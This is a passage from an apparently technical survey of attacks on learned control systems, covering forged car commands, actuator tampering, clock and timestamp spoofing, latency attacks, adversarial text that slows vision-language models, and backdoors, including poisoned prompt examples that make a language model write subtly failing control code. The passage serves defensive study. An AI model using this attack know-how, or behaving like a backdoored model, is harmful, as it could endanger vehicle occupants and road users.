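An attacker can tamper with actuation at several points. An attacker who has broken into the computer's memory can overwrite a command after the policy computes it. On a vehicle or industrial network, the attacker can send forged commands. Electrical interference can alter the signal that drives a motor. Some small motors, for example, turn to an angle set by the length of an electrical pulse, so interference that makes the pulse seem longer turns them too far. The attacker can also alter the actuator itself, for instance by damaging a drone's propeller so that every command produces less thrust.

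### Forged commands on real cars

Every computer on a car's CAN bus receives every message, and standard messages carry no proof of who sent them. Koscher, Czeskis, Roesner and colleagues showed in laboratory and road tests (*Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile*, 2010) that an attacker who controls almost any one of these computers can override the driver. They stopped the engine, braked individual wheels and disabled the brakes. According to *Security of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014), they also cut the power steering, and reproduced the engine and steering attacks with the car on a stand and its wheels turning at 40 miles an hour.

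Critics objected that such an attacker would need physical access to the car. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek did use a wired connection in 2013 to take control of computers in a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how they remotely controlled some physical functions of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee. According to CERT/CC, an organisation that publishes warnings about software flaws, they could disable the transmission and, at lower speeds, stop the engine or apply or disable the brakes. At that stage they could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

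A year later they used the car's automatic parking system to turn the wheel sharply while the car was moving (Engadget, *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel*, 2016). To do this, they bypassed a check that normally blocked such commands above 5 miles an hour. Their Jeep lacked the manufacturer's security update, and the manufacturer disputed that anyone could still do this remotely.

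The road tests had a human driver, but a learned policy would be in the same position if the brakes did not respond. Its braking command would be correct, and only the car's motion would show the failure.

### How a policy responds to the wrong action

In the one-variable car from the last section, the effect of tampering depends heavily on its kind. With a gain of 0.5 and the set point at the lane centre, the policy commands u = −0.5x, where x is the offset, and each action moves the car sideways by u′.

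| Tampering | Applied action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at half strength | 0.5u | The offset shrinks by 25% a step instead of 50% |
| Constant push | u + 10 cm | The car settles 20 cm from the centre |
| Reversed steering | −u | The offset grows by 50% a step |
| Replaced command | 10 cm | The car moves 10 cm further over at each step |

Feedback compensates for the first attack and limits the effect of the second. Under the third, the policy's own corrections enlarge the error, so an offset of 1 centimetre grows to 58 centimetres in ten steps. Under the fourth, the policy's commands have no effect.

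These results hold for any controller that follows the rule u = −0.5x, learned or not. A proportional-integral-derivative controller can remove the 20-centimetre offset, because the accumulated error grows until the steering cancels the push. A policy that receives only the current offset cannot do this, because it gives the same command at 20 centimetres whether the car has just met a gust or the attacker has been pushing it for a minute.

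A learned policy may also respond badly to offsets it never saw in training, which the table leaves out. The linear rule steers back twice as hard when the offset doubles, at any distance. If a network's training data contained no offsets above 50 centimetres, nothing in its training determines what it does at 80. It may steer back too weakly, or steer away from the centre. An attacker might therefore only have to push the car outside the range covered in training, because the policy's own errors may then complete the attack.

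Actuator tampering is often easier to detect than false sensor data because the measurements remain genuine. The estimator's predictions assume that the car carries out u, so in this example the first residual after the attack begins is d plus noise. The exceptions are disturbances too small to stand out from the noise and zero-dynamics attacks, whose effects cancel in the measurements. But detection may come too late to prevent a crash.

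### How much damage can a small disturbance do?

As with false observations, an attacker with a limited budget should save it for critical states. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) tested this on reinforcement learning policies by comparing two attackers. Both knew the policy's network and had a copy of its training environment. One chose the most harmful disturbance at each step, up to a fixed size b. The other simulated the next H steps and divided a total budget B among them. Setting b = B/H gave both the same total budget over H steps.

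The main task was Lunar Lander, where a policy controls a simulated spacecraft's vertical and sideways engines. With a budget of B = 3 over H = 5 steps, only the attacker who planned ahead reduced the policy's score. With B = 5, both attackers did, but the one who planned ahead did much more damage. The advantage of planning shrank at larger budgets, when even a badly timed attack was strong enough. The budgets were not tiny, since each control runs from −1 to 1 and a budget of 3 over five steps averages 30 per cent of one control's full range per step.

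In one run, the attack made the spacecraft take off again after it had landed and hover until time ran out. This lowered the reward because it wasted fuel, but the spacecraft didn't crash. A lower reward therefore doesn't necessarily mean physical harm.

More recent results separate random disturbances from ones chosen by an attacker. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on policies that control simulated walking and running robots. The disturbance d to each motor command satisfies |d| ≤ ε, with ε between 0.1 and 0.3 in training, depending on the task. The strongest attacker learned to estimate the policy's future reward under continued attack, then chose the disturbance that minimized this estimate.

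For a four-legged robot called Ant, random disturbances lowered the average score of an ordinary policy by 2 per cent, while the strongest attack lowered it by 87 per cent. For the two-legged HalfCheetah, the figures were 8 and 70 per cent. As with images, coping well with random noise gives little protection against disturbances chosen by an attacker.

### Training against an adversary

Action-robust training exposes the policy to such disturbances while it learns. Its objective is

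max over π of min over d of (expected total reward when u′ = π(s) + d), with |d| ≤ ε

Action-robust training looks for a policy π that maximises reward under the most damaging disturbance. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle closely and earn 10 points, or leave a wide gap and earn 8. If the worst disturbance reduces these scores to 0 and 7, ordinary training favours the close pass, while action-robust training favours the wide one. When there is no attack, the action-robust policy earns 2 points fewer than the ordinary one.

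Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, studied two versions. In one, an adversary replaces the policy's action with probability α. In the other, the plant receives a mixture,

u′ = (1 − α)u + αū

where ū is the adversary's action. They compare the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight. The policy and the adversary train together, each adjusting to the other.

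In most of the simulated tasks, the robust policies did better than ordinary ones even without disturbances, and they also coped better with robots that were heavier or lighter than in training. One exception was balancing a pole. The suspected reason was that the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task.

Nie and colleagues got a very different result when they tested this method against their own. Their method estimates two expected rewards for each action, one in normal operation and one if every later action suffers the worst disturbance, and it doesn't train a separate adversary. The policy maximises a weighted average of the two rewards. When improving one would worsen the other, training removes the conflicting part of each adjustment.

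The table gives the average score without an attack, followed by the score under the strongest attack.

| Task | Ordinary training | Tessler and colleagues' method | Nie and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 → 719 | 705 → 56 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 → 740 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 → 621 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,618 → 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 → 2,941 | 1,461 → 676 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

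In this comparison, the older method reduced normal performance by 85 per cent on HalfCheetah but only 9 per cent on Hopper. Tessler and colleagues had tuned their settings on Hopper, which may partly explain the difference. They also compared their method with an older learning algorithm, so their ordinary policies were probably easier to beat.

With the newer method, robustness need not reduce normal performance, but the protection is uneven. On Ant, the method roughly quadrupled the score under attack. On HalfCheetah, the gain was smaller than the variation between runs, and the robust policy still lost 73 per cent of its normal score under attack.

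Training can also focus on a few critical moments. In *Keep on Going* (2025), the adversary disturbs both the observations and the actions of a humanoid robot's policy but is penalized for each step it attacks, so it learns to do the most damage in the fewest steps. The method is also meant to handle accidental errors, including slow motors and mechanical wear.

### Can a policy learn to compensate?

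A policy with a memory of recent states and actions can compare what it commanded with what happened. If the car keeps ending up 10 centimetres too far right, the policy can command a position 10 centimetres further left. This works against an added disturbance as long as the actuator has enough capacity left to offset it. If the attacker replaces the command altogether, the policy can compensate only through another actuator that can produce the same effect.

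*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) adds a memory of this kind to a simulated drone. The researchers first trained a "teacher" that received information about which command the attacker was changing, by how much and for how long. A "student" then learned to infer the same information from the last 80 time steps of the drone's motion and actions. A second network, the monitor, sits between the policy and the motors. It receives the possibly altered command, the student's inference and a prediction of the drone's next state, and outputs a corrected command.

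The evaluation compared ASGARD with an ordinary learned policy and ARMOR, an earlier method for withstanding false sensor data. Each entry gives the share of missions completed, then the share that ended in a crash.

| Command altered | Ordinary policy | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (forward and back) | 18%, 69% | 25%, 57% | 95%, 0% |
| Roll (sideways) | 19%, 80% | 23%, 75% | 94%, 0% |
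| Thrust (up and down) | 61%, 3% | 68%, 0% | 97%, 0% |
| Gain (overall speed) | 64%, 35% | 85%, 14% | 94%, 0% |
| All four | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 67%, 10% |

The ordinary policy did about as badly even when its training included the teacher's information about the attacks. This suggests that having this information in training is not enough if the policy cannot detect an attack in flight. ASGARD also handled some kinds of attack that were not in its training. After training only on pitch attacks, it completed an average of 77 per cent of missions under the other three kinds, but after training only on gain attacks, it completed 44 per cent under a pitch attack.

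These results depend on where the attacker intervenes. The monitor can correct a command altered before it reaches the monitor, but not one altered afterwards by a forged network message or interference at the motor. An attacker might also overwrite the monitor's output in memory. Salehi and Pattabiraman assume that the attacker cannot change the policy or the monitor, so a protected second copy of the policy could recompute the original command from the same input, a simpler remedy that the comparison omits.

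### Faults and attackers who adapt

A worn motor or bent propeller usually behaves much the same from one second to the next, so a policy has time to adapt to it. An attacker can wait until the policy has adapted and then change the disturbance. Suppose a car's policy has learned to cancel a push of 10 centimetres to the right at each step. If the attacker reverses the push, the push and the correction both move the car left, and it travels 20 centimetres in that step, twice as far as it would have without the adaptation.

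Salehi and Pattabiraman tested gradually growing attacks on the roll command, and ASGARD completed every mission. But they used fixed schedules and did not optimise the attacks against the monitor. *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains stealthy attackers in simulation, identifies a related weakness in an earlier learned defence. That defence was designed to counter one learned attacker, so its performance against disturbances with a different frequency, size or pattern is unknown.

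There is also little evidence from physical machines. Koscher, Miller and Valasek used real cars, but their experiments do not show how a learned policy would react. Lee, Tessler, Nie, Salehi and their colleagues tested learned policies only in simulators, where a disturbance reaches the motor exactly as the attacker specifies. A real motor responds late and cannot follow every rapid change, which might weaken an attack or make the policy's corrections less effective. Salehi and Pattabiraman leave the transfer from simulation to a real drone to later work.

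## How do delays and false clocks affect learned systems?

A timing attack can make a control loop unstable without changing a single measurement or command, because a late correction can push the wrong way. In the one-variable car with a gain of 0.5, if each measurement reaches the controller d steps late, the offset x follows

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.5x(k − d)

Suppose a gust pushes the car 10 centimetres to the right. When the measurements are two steps old, the car swings to 7.5 centimetres on the left, then 5.6 on the right, and eventually settles. When they are three steps old, it swings to 12.5 centimetres on the left, then 15 on the right, and the swings keep growing.

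### How much delay can a loop tolerate?

Engineers call the longest delay that a loop can tolerate its *delay margin*. To calculate it, they imagine the car weaving in a regular wave, which the controller answers with corrections that lag slightly behind. At the *crossover frequency*, a correction comes back exactly as large as the error that caused it. The *phase margin* is the extra lag at that frequency, measured as an angle, that would make the correction reinforce the error. A delay adds lag in proportion to the frequency, so

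delay margin = phase margin / crossover frequency

A loop with a phase margin of 0.785 radians (45 degrees) and a crossover frequency of 5 radians per second can tolerate a delay of 0.785/5, or about 0.16 seconds, which is roughly three frames from a camera running at 20 frames per second. A loop with the same phase margin and twice the crossover frequency can tolerate only half as much delay. Ordinary delays also count toward this limit, so if the camera and detector already take 0.1 seconds that the calculation left out, an attacker has to add only about 0.06 seconds to reach it.

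The formula assumes a linear loop with one crossover frequency. An engineer can approximate a learned policy by a linear rule near normal operation and calculate its margin, but the policy may respond more sharply under other conditions and tolerate less delay there.

An attacker can use up the margin by delaying or blocking messages. A controller that reuses its last measurement after three lost camera frames is working with data 0.15 seconds older than usual. Competition for the processor has a similar effect, because it delays the command even if the measurement arrived on time. With a false clock, the data may arrive promptly, but software that relies on their timestamps combines them with data from the wrong moment.

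### How can an attacker falsify a clock?

Most computers keep time by counting the oscillations of a quartz crystal. The crystal's frequency drifts with temperature, so the computer regularly corrects its clock against a reference. Nasrullah and Anwar, in *SoK: State of the time*, divide attacks on clocks into those that make a clock jump, run at the wrong speed or become less precise. A clock that runs at the wrong speed can distort an estimate of motion. If it counts 0.9 seconds for every real second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second appears to travel at about 33.

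An attacker can shift a computer's clock by delaying its network synchronisation messages, even if they are encrypted. The computer typically exchanges messages with a reference clock and sets its time as if they took equally long in both directions. If an attacker delays the messages in one direction by 20 milliseconds, the clock will be wrong by half that, 10 milliseconds. The messages are genuine, so their signatures remain valid. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites work by Barreto and colleagues showing that a delay device on the network can do this to any such protocol without the protocol detecting it.

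The same paper describes how false satellite signals can put wrong timestamps on measurements in power grids, which locate faults partly by comparing the phase of the current at different places. In a 50-hertz grid, a clock error of 1 millisecond causes a phase error of 18 degrees.

An attacker can also falsify time inside the vehicle. Nasrullah and Anwar describe how someone with privileged access to a car's software could give each sensor a clock that runs at a different speed. The attacker would not need to know anything about machine learning or be near the car.

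### The DejaVu attack

Cameras and LiDARs take measurements at different rates, so a car that combines them has to decide which image belongs with which scan. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, exploited this step with an attack they call DejaVu. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Each sensor attaches a timestamp to its image or scan and sends it to the fusion software.
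2. The attacker changes a timestamp but leaves the image or scan intact.
3. The software pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is closest, and accepts the pair if the difference is within a tolerance.
4. The trained fusion model receives views from two different moments and treats them as one scene.

In the paper's example, a LiDAR scan taken at 163 milliseconds has a timestamp of 183 milliseconds, and the software pairs it with the wrong camera image. The tolerance limits only the difference between the *reported* times, |t_C − t_L|, so the true times, u_C and u_L, may be much further apart. An attacker can create the same mismatch by disturbing the clocks, or by impersonating a sensor and sending its old scans with new timestamps, which is a form of replay.

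The researchers applied delays to recorded driving data and tested two detection models and a tracking model. The detection scores account for both missed objects and false alarms. The tracking score also penalises the model for confusing one car with another.

| Model and task | Delayed data | Change in score for cars |
|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, detection | Camera, 1 frame | Almost none |
| MVXNet, detection | LiDAR, 1 frame | 84.1 → 9.7 (−88.5%) |
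| BEVFusion, detection | Camera, 1 frame | −7.4% |
| BEVFusion, detection | LiDAR, 1 frame | 88.8 → 30.5 (−65.6%) |
| BEVFusion, detection | Both, 1 frame | 88.8 → 9.6 (−89.2%) |
| MMF-JDT, tracking | Camera, 3 frames | −73% |
| MMF-JDT, tracking | Both, 5 frames each | −1.4% |
| MMF-JDT, tracking | Both, random delays | −60.5% |

One late scan can greatly reduce a detection score. Benchmarks often measure overlap, the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A car moving at 30 metres per second relative to the sensor travels 3 metres in the 0.1 seconds between scans in the KITTI recordings. If the car is 4.5 metres long and moves along its own length, the old and new boxes share 1.5 metres of length and together cover 7.5 metres, so the overlap is 0.2.

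KITTI's usual rule counts a car as detected only if its predicted and true boxes overlap by at least 0.7. A shift of 80 centimetres is enough to break that rule, and a car moving at 8 metres per second relative to the sensor shifts that far in 0.1 seconds. The 88.5 per cent loss may therefore reflect many cars that the model detected slightly out of place rather than missed. Such an error could matter a great deal for a car crossing just ahead but very little for one far down the road.

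The tracking results have the opposite problem, because the score evidently does not penalise a delay shared by both sensors. It hardly changed when both were five frames late, since the delayed images and scans still agreed with each other. But five KITTI frames last half a second, so a car that acted on them would be responding to where traffic was half a second earlier.

The two detectors' results are also not directly comparable, because MVXNet ran on KITTI and BEVFusion ran on nuScenes. In nuScenes, the LiDAR scans 20 times a second but annotations come only twice a second, so one frame of delay might mean as much as half a second. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* cites experiments by Finkenzeller and colleagues in which LiDAR was much more sensitive to delay than cameras, which supports the finding that detectors depend heavily on timely LiDAR data.

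A conventional estimator can use a correct timestamp to compensate for delay by adding the distance the car has travelled since the measurement. A fusion model trained only on synchronised data has no examples from which to learn this correction. But if the timestamp is false, the conventional estimator also gets the wrong answer.

### From mismatched data to a collision

Shahriar and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could produce these mismatches on real network hardware. Four small computers on an automotive Ethernet network served as the camera, LiDAR, fusion software and attacker, and the two sensor computers replayed KITTI recordings. The synchronisation protocol does not authenticate the reference clock, so the attacker's computer could become the reference clock and repeatedly set the time back. The sensors' clocks recovered at different moments, and the fusion software began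 to accept pairs of camera and LiDAR data whose true times differed by more than its 0.1-second tolerance.

In a second test, the team attacked Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulated district of Tokyo by sending it old LiDAR scans with new timestamps. The attack caused the head-on collision mentioned earlier and also made the car brake sharply for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disrupted the car's estimate of its own position, so the car drifted out of its lane or hit kerbs.

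These demonstrations show that a timing error can pass through a complete driving system, but they don't measure how often it causes accidents. The researchers did not test a physical car, and acknowledge that random delays on a real network might make the timing harder to control. The attacker also needs access to the vehicle's network.

### Competition for the processor

A control program can miss its deadline because another program is using the computer. Ma and colleagues describe Chronos, a 2021 attack in which a task without special privileges interferes with time-critical ones. This task may not have permission to read or change the controller's data, but programs on the same computer usually share memory and other hardware, so heavy use by one can slow another.

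Engineers guard against this by calculating each task's *worst-case response time*, the longest it can take to finish when more urgent tasks interrupt it. Sain, Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the standard equation for a single processor:

R = C + sum over more urgent tasks of ⌈R/T_j⌉ × C_j

Here C is the task's own longest running time, each more urgent task j starts every T_j seconds and runs for at most C_j, and the brackets mean rounding up. If a control task needs 4 milliseconds and a more urgent perception task needs 10 milliseconds out of every 33, the control task finishes within 14 milliseconds. If an unusual image makes perception take 30 milliseconds, the control task may take 64 milliseconds to finish, because perception starts again before control finishes.

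Giving control the higher priority avoids this delay, but the controller may then run on time with outdated information about the road. In either case, the guarantee depends on knowing the longest running time of every task involved.

A perfectly regular schedule creates a different weakness. Sain and colleagues study an attacker who has compromised an untrusted program on the same computer as the controller. The attacker can infer when the controller will next run by observing when more urgent tasks interrupt this program. If the program runs after the controller stores its command but before the system sends it, the attacker can overwrite the command. As in other actuator attacks, a false command causes the damage, but here the attacker needs to know the schedule to deliver it.

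### Why can one image take longer to process than another?

A conventional controller such as u = −Kx̂ performs the same multiplications whatever the car is doing, so an input can't make it run much longer. Model predictive control is a partial exception because its solver may need more iterations for some states, but engineers can cap the number. Most neural networks also perform a fixed number of operations on an image of a given size, and the computation that varies with the input usually comes after the network.

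A typical detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, then compares them to remove duplicates. With n boxes, this can take about n²/2 comparisons, or 5,000 for 100 boxes and 50 million for 10,000. An attacker can alter the image so that the detector proposes thousands of boxes for objects that do not exist. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports one attack that raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000. Total processing time rose much less, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, because the rest of the work did not grow.

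Overloading the tracker can have a larger effect. *SlowTrack* (2023) explains that a tracker compares each new detection with every object on record, so its work grows with the number of detections multiplied by the number of tracks. False tracks also stay on record for several frames, so they accumulate. In a later measurement cited by Gu and colleagues, the attack increased the average number of tracks from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. In the original simulations, the attack caused crashes in about 95 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent for earlier attacks.

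*SlowPerception* (2024) used a projector to create many false objects in the scene. It reported collisions in 97 per cent of simulated runs and an average delay of 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 75 metres.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that overloading the *detector* would work in practice. Gu and colleagues report that Monteuuis and colleagues independently tested four published attacks on 15 versions of the YOLO detector. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes, so an attacker would have to know the exact model. Monteuuis and colleagues also calculated that when a graphics processor removes the duplicate boxes, no attack could create enough boxes to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The newer detectors had lower built-in limits on the number of boxes.

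Some newer detectors avoid the duplicate-removal step. *TrackFlood* (2026) shows that an attacker can still make them report many false objects, which moves the overload to the tracker. With changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, total time with one tracker rose by 9 to 47 per cent, and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. With much more visible changes of up to 32 levels and a different tracker, total time rose more than 13-fold and every frame missed the deadline.

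### When does slower processing become a safety problem?

A large slowdown in one component may have little effect on the whole system. If an attack makes a component take A times as long, and that component normally accounts for a fraction f of the total time, the total grows by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1)

SlowTrack slowed tracking by an average factor of 454 but the whole camera pipeline by a factor of only 28. Gu and colleagues note that these figures are consistent with tracking normally taking only a few per cent of the pipeline's total time.

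The system misses its deadline D only if the slower total exceeds it. With a normal total time T, the attack has to achieve

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Suppose a pipeline normally takes 15 milliseconds and has a deadline of 33. If tracking takes 10 per cent of that time, the attacker has to make it 13 times slower for the pipeline to miss its deadline. If tracking takes half the time, 3.4 times slower is enough. A faster computer makes the attack harder even if the software stays the same, because it leaves more time before the deadline.

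Missing a processing deadline also does not necessarily make the car unstable. The loop in the earlier example could tolerate a delay of 160 milliseconds, so one frame that takes 41 milliseconds would probably do no harm. Delays that persist or accumulate are more dangerous.

A message from another vehicle can also slow perception. Gu and colleagues report that CP-FREEZER, an attack on cars that share sensor data by radio, increased processing time more than 90-fold and took it above 3 seconds per frame on a vehicle testbed.

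### Signs that make a robot think for longer

The running time of large vision-language models can vary even more because they write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They stop when they produce an end marker or reach a length limit. An attacker who makes the model write a longer answer therefore delays the robot's decision, even if the decision is correct.

Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, tested whether readable text placed in road scenes could slow vision-language models. They searched for text that made one model reason at length, then tried the four best examples on 3,000 new images with three models. Although the developer's prompt asked for a one-sentence driving decision, the strongest text made a model take up to 6.96 times as long. Printed signs viewed by a robot's camera caused slowdowns of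 up to 4.74 times.

Two of the three models belong to different families from the model used in the search, so the attacker does not need access to the target model's weights. However, these are the largest slowdowns, and they do not show how often a robot would fail. The main tests measured response time on data-centre processors, without a moving car. All three models date from 2025.

The effect of a slowdown on a robot depends on what the model controls. If a decision normally takes one second, a sevenfold slowdown adds six seconds, and a car moving at 10 metres per second would travel another 60 metres in that time. Even a one-second response is too slow to steer the car in the earlier delay example, so a faster controller would have to keep the car in its lane. But that controller might continue towards a blocked road while it waits for the model's decision.

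Gu and colleagues report that VidDoS, which lengthens a model's answers by adding a patch to video, increased the number of tokens more than 205-fold and response time more than 15-fold on three models. In another attack, a backdoor makes a driving model write unusually long responses when a particular reflection appears in the camera image. When an attack drives the model to its length limit, the slowdown depends mainly on the developer's settings. If a normal answer has 50 tokens and the limit is 1,000, the model can write at most 20 times as many tokens as usual.

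An attack can also stop a robot without adding computation. Gu and colleagues cite FreezeVLA, which uses an altered image to make vision-language-action models ignore further instructions. It succeeded 76 per cent of the time on average. A limit on running time would not prevent this, because the model finishes on time without producing a useful action.

### Protecting the clock and checking that data are fresh

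Authentication can stop an impostor from becoming the reference clock or sending scans under a sensor's name, but it cannot stop an attacker from delaying genuine synchronisation messages. *PTPsec* (2024) detects such delays by comparing how long messages take over several paths between the same computers. On a hardware testbed, it detected and corrected every delay attack tried, including those in which the delay grew gradually. The method requires a network with spare paths, and an attacker who controls every path could presumably defeat it.

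A signature also cannot show that a sensor's clock was right when the sensor timestamped the measurement. Some systems protect the clock in a secure area of the processor that even the operating system cannot alter. Nasrullah and Anwar warn that two such designs require applications to run inside the same secure area to get trustworthy time, which could expose the area's other contents to untrusted programs.

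Software can instead check whether the content of the data is fresh. Shahriar and colleagues trained a detector to compare camera and LiDAR data over three consecutive messages. When the attack was constant, the detector scored an attacked sample above a normal one 97 per cent of the time on KITTI and 99 per cent on nuScenes. Under random timing changes, the figures fell to 92 and 88 per cent. The researchers tested the detector on the same datasets from which it learned normal behaviour, so they caution that it may work less well on other roads or against an attacker who adapts.

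Comparing the two sensors does not reveal a delay if the attacker delays both equally, because their data still agree. To detect the delay, the car needs a third source, such as wheel speed or a motion sensor, with its own trustworthy clock.

### The cost of guaranteed timing

Reserving processor time for the controller prevents less important programs from delaying it, but the reserved time may go unused. Randomising the schedule makes the controller's next run harder to predict. Sain and colleagues point out that randomisation can also increase the controller's exposure if it doesn't account for where the attacker's program runs, and that large random delays can cause missed deadlines.

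Their own method, SecureRT, delays the controller by carefully chosen amounts so that untrusted programs seldom run while its command is vulnerable. It limits the delay so that every task meets its deadline and the controller still performs acceptably. In the one-variable car, if each step lasts T seconds and the new command arrives δ seconds late, the plant follows the old command until then:

x(k+1) = x(k) + (1 − δ/T)u(k) + (δ/T)u(k − 1)

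Suppose the car is 10 centimetres off centre, the previous command was zero, and the new command arrives halfway through the step. The first correction then removes 2.5 centimetres instead of 5. SecureRT designs the controller to allow for such delays, but it applies the delays only after an anomaly detector raises an alarm, so a stealthy attack might never activate the defence. The calculation assumes a linear plant and controller, and does not transfer directly to a learned policy.

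### Limiting the work

A limit on computation works only if the software applies it before the slow step. Limiting a detector to ten final boxes reduces the tracker's work, but it does not save the detector any time if it has already compared 19,000 candidates. Gu and colleagues describe TrackShield, which limits the number of tracks and detections before the tracker compares them and removes tracks that are probably false. Under the SlowTrack attack, it reduced tracking time from 140 to 6.3 milliseconds and the share of missed deadlines from 100 to 0.7 per cent, while adding about a millisecond to each frame.

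The limit controlled the delay but did not restore accurate tracking under attack. A stricter setting also cut the tracking score in normal operation from 57.2 to 14.7. In a crowded street, real pedestrians and cars may exceed the limit, and the software then has to choose which to ignore. TrackFlood tested a limit that almost eliminated the slowdown for one detector but let through only 42 per cent of the detections in clean images.

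Training the detector to resist the attack avoids a fixed limit. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) used this training to raise the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a small onboard computer, according to Gu and colleagues. The training reduces the number of false boxes but does not guarantee a maximum running time, so a new attack might still use an input that takes a long time to process.

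For a language model, a strict limit on output tokens also limits the number of writing steps, but the robot experiments showed that asking the model to be brief does not. A model that reaches the limit may not have given a decision, so the robot needs a safe fallback action. If that action is to stop, an attacker can keep the robot stationary by leaving the sign in view.

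## Where does the classical framework fail?

Learned components violate several of the classical framework's assumptions about the control loop. Engineers can fix some of the resulting problems by widening a definition, but others require a new category.

### Does a false belief require a false measurement?

In Teixeira and colleagues' equations, an attacker misleads the controller about the plant by adding a false signal b_y to a measurement. A patch on the road adds no such signal. The camera records the road accurately, but the lane-detection network still estimates the car's position incorrectly.

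The assumption was never strictly true, even for simple sensors. Holding a lighter under a thermostat makes it accurately report a temperature higher than the rest of the room's. But the attacker has to heat the sensor by as many degrees as they want the reading to be off. With learned perception, a pattern can shift the estimated lane without moving the real lane lines.

Engineers can repair the framework by treating the network's output as the measurement. Let e describe how the scene looks, including its paint, signs, light and other objects. The network's error v_P then depends on the scene as well as the state, and changing the scene from e to e′ has the effect

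b_y = v_P(x, e′) − v_P(x, e)

An attack that changes the scene still fits the classical equation, but the analysis changes in two ways. The attacker can no longer choose the error b_y freely, because changing the scene can produce only some errors, and which errors are possible varies as the car moves. Access to the scene must also count as a disruption resource, even though the scene lies outside the system's own channels.

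### Is an attack an added term in a known equation?

The additive form can represent any false image as the true image plus a difference. It is useful in a linear loop because the added term has the same effect whatever the plant's state, so the operator can work out the most damaging bias once for all states.

A trained detector does not behave this way, because the same attack can change its output in one scene and not in another. Suppose it reports a stop sign when a score exceeds 0.5, and a sticker lowers the score by 0.2. If the score drops from 0.9 to 0.7, the rest of the car receives the same output as before, but if it drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the detector no longer reports the sign. The sticker's effect therefore depends on distance, light and everything else that affects the score.

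The equation is also known only in a limited sense. An engineer who has the network's weights can calculate its output for any image, but usually has no practical formula for finding the image that produces the worst output. Engineers therefore search for inputs that make the system fail. Finding one proves that the system is vulnerable, but a failed search proves little, because a better search might succeed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) contrasts this with cryptography, where designers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, so the evidence for most defences comes from tests.

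Khazraei and colleagues recovered a provable result by having the attacker subtract an offset from the state instead of from the image. The attacker replaces the camera image with the view from the resulting fake state, and the classical theory of hidden offsets then largely applies. This method works only if the attacker can replace the whole image. No general equation has replaced the linear one for attackers who can only add a sticker.

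### Do small errors have small effects?

If the one-variable car has a gain of 0.5 and its measured offset is wrong by at most 10 centimetres, each step halves the true offset and then adds at most 5 centimetres. A car that starts in the centre therefore never strays more than 10 centimetres from it. This guarantee requires the measurement error to be bounded and its effect on the car's position to be proportional to its size.

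Learned perception can break both conditions. The network's error may be any size far from its training data, and a small change in its input can change its output completely. Engineers measure this sensitivity with the *Lipschitz constant* L, the smallest number for which

‖P(z + b) − P(z)‖ ≤ L‖b‖

for every image z and every change b. In the earlier model of a stop sign with 10,000 pixels, changing every pixel by 0.01 could move the score by 1. If ‖b‖ stands for the largest change to any pixel, L is therefore 100. If a network with the same sensitivity reported an offset in metres, a barely visible change could move the estimate by a metre. The engineer would still have a guarantee, but it would allow the car to leave its lane. When the output jumps from "no car" to "car", no finite L exists.

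The framework extends to learned perception wherever engineers can show that L is small or that the error stays below a bound such as γ. They can sometimes show this near normal operation. Outside that region, the classical guarantees do not apply.

### Does the attack happen during operation?

The model that Teixeira and colleagues use starts with a sound controller, and the attacker then begins to falsify data. But someone who plants a backdoor through a simulator carries out most of the attack before the car first drives.

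A backdoor in the driving policy undermines the meaning of "normal operation", because an engineer who records attack-free drives to set the detector's threshold is recording a policy that is already compromised. When the trigger appears, the measurements are genuine and the car moves as commanded, so the residual can stay at its usual level. The three resource axes also understate this attacker's capability, because they measure what someone can know, read and alter in the running loop, and at that stage the attacker may need only a printed patch.

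An attacker could always alter a conventional controller in the factory, before delivery. Learned components give the attacker a new method, because ordinary training data can carry the attack.

Attacks also do not always belong clearly to either training or operation. Ma and colleagues describe attackers who poison the worked examples in a language model's prompt. The model then writes control code that looks sound but fails when a particular object is in view, although nobody has changed the model's weights. If a carmaker retrains its network every few months, each retraining gives attackers another chance to tamper with it. Huang and colleagues found that engineers usually model threats early in a system's development and are unlikely to anticipate the methods attackers adopt later. Cyber-physical systems may run for many years, so an early threat model can become badly outdated.

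The classical framework needs a new dimension for the stage of the system's life at which the attacker acts, because a wider sensor model would not capture it.

### Are data and commands separate?

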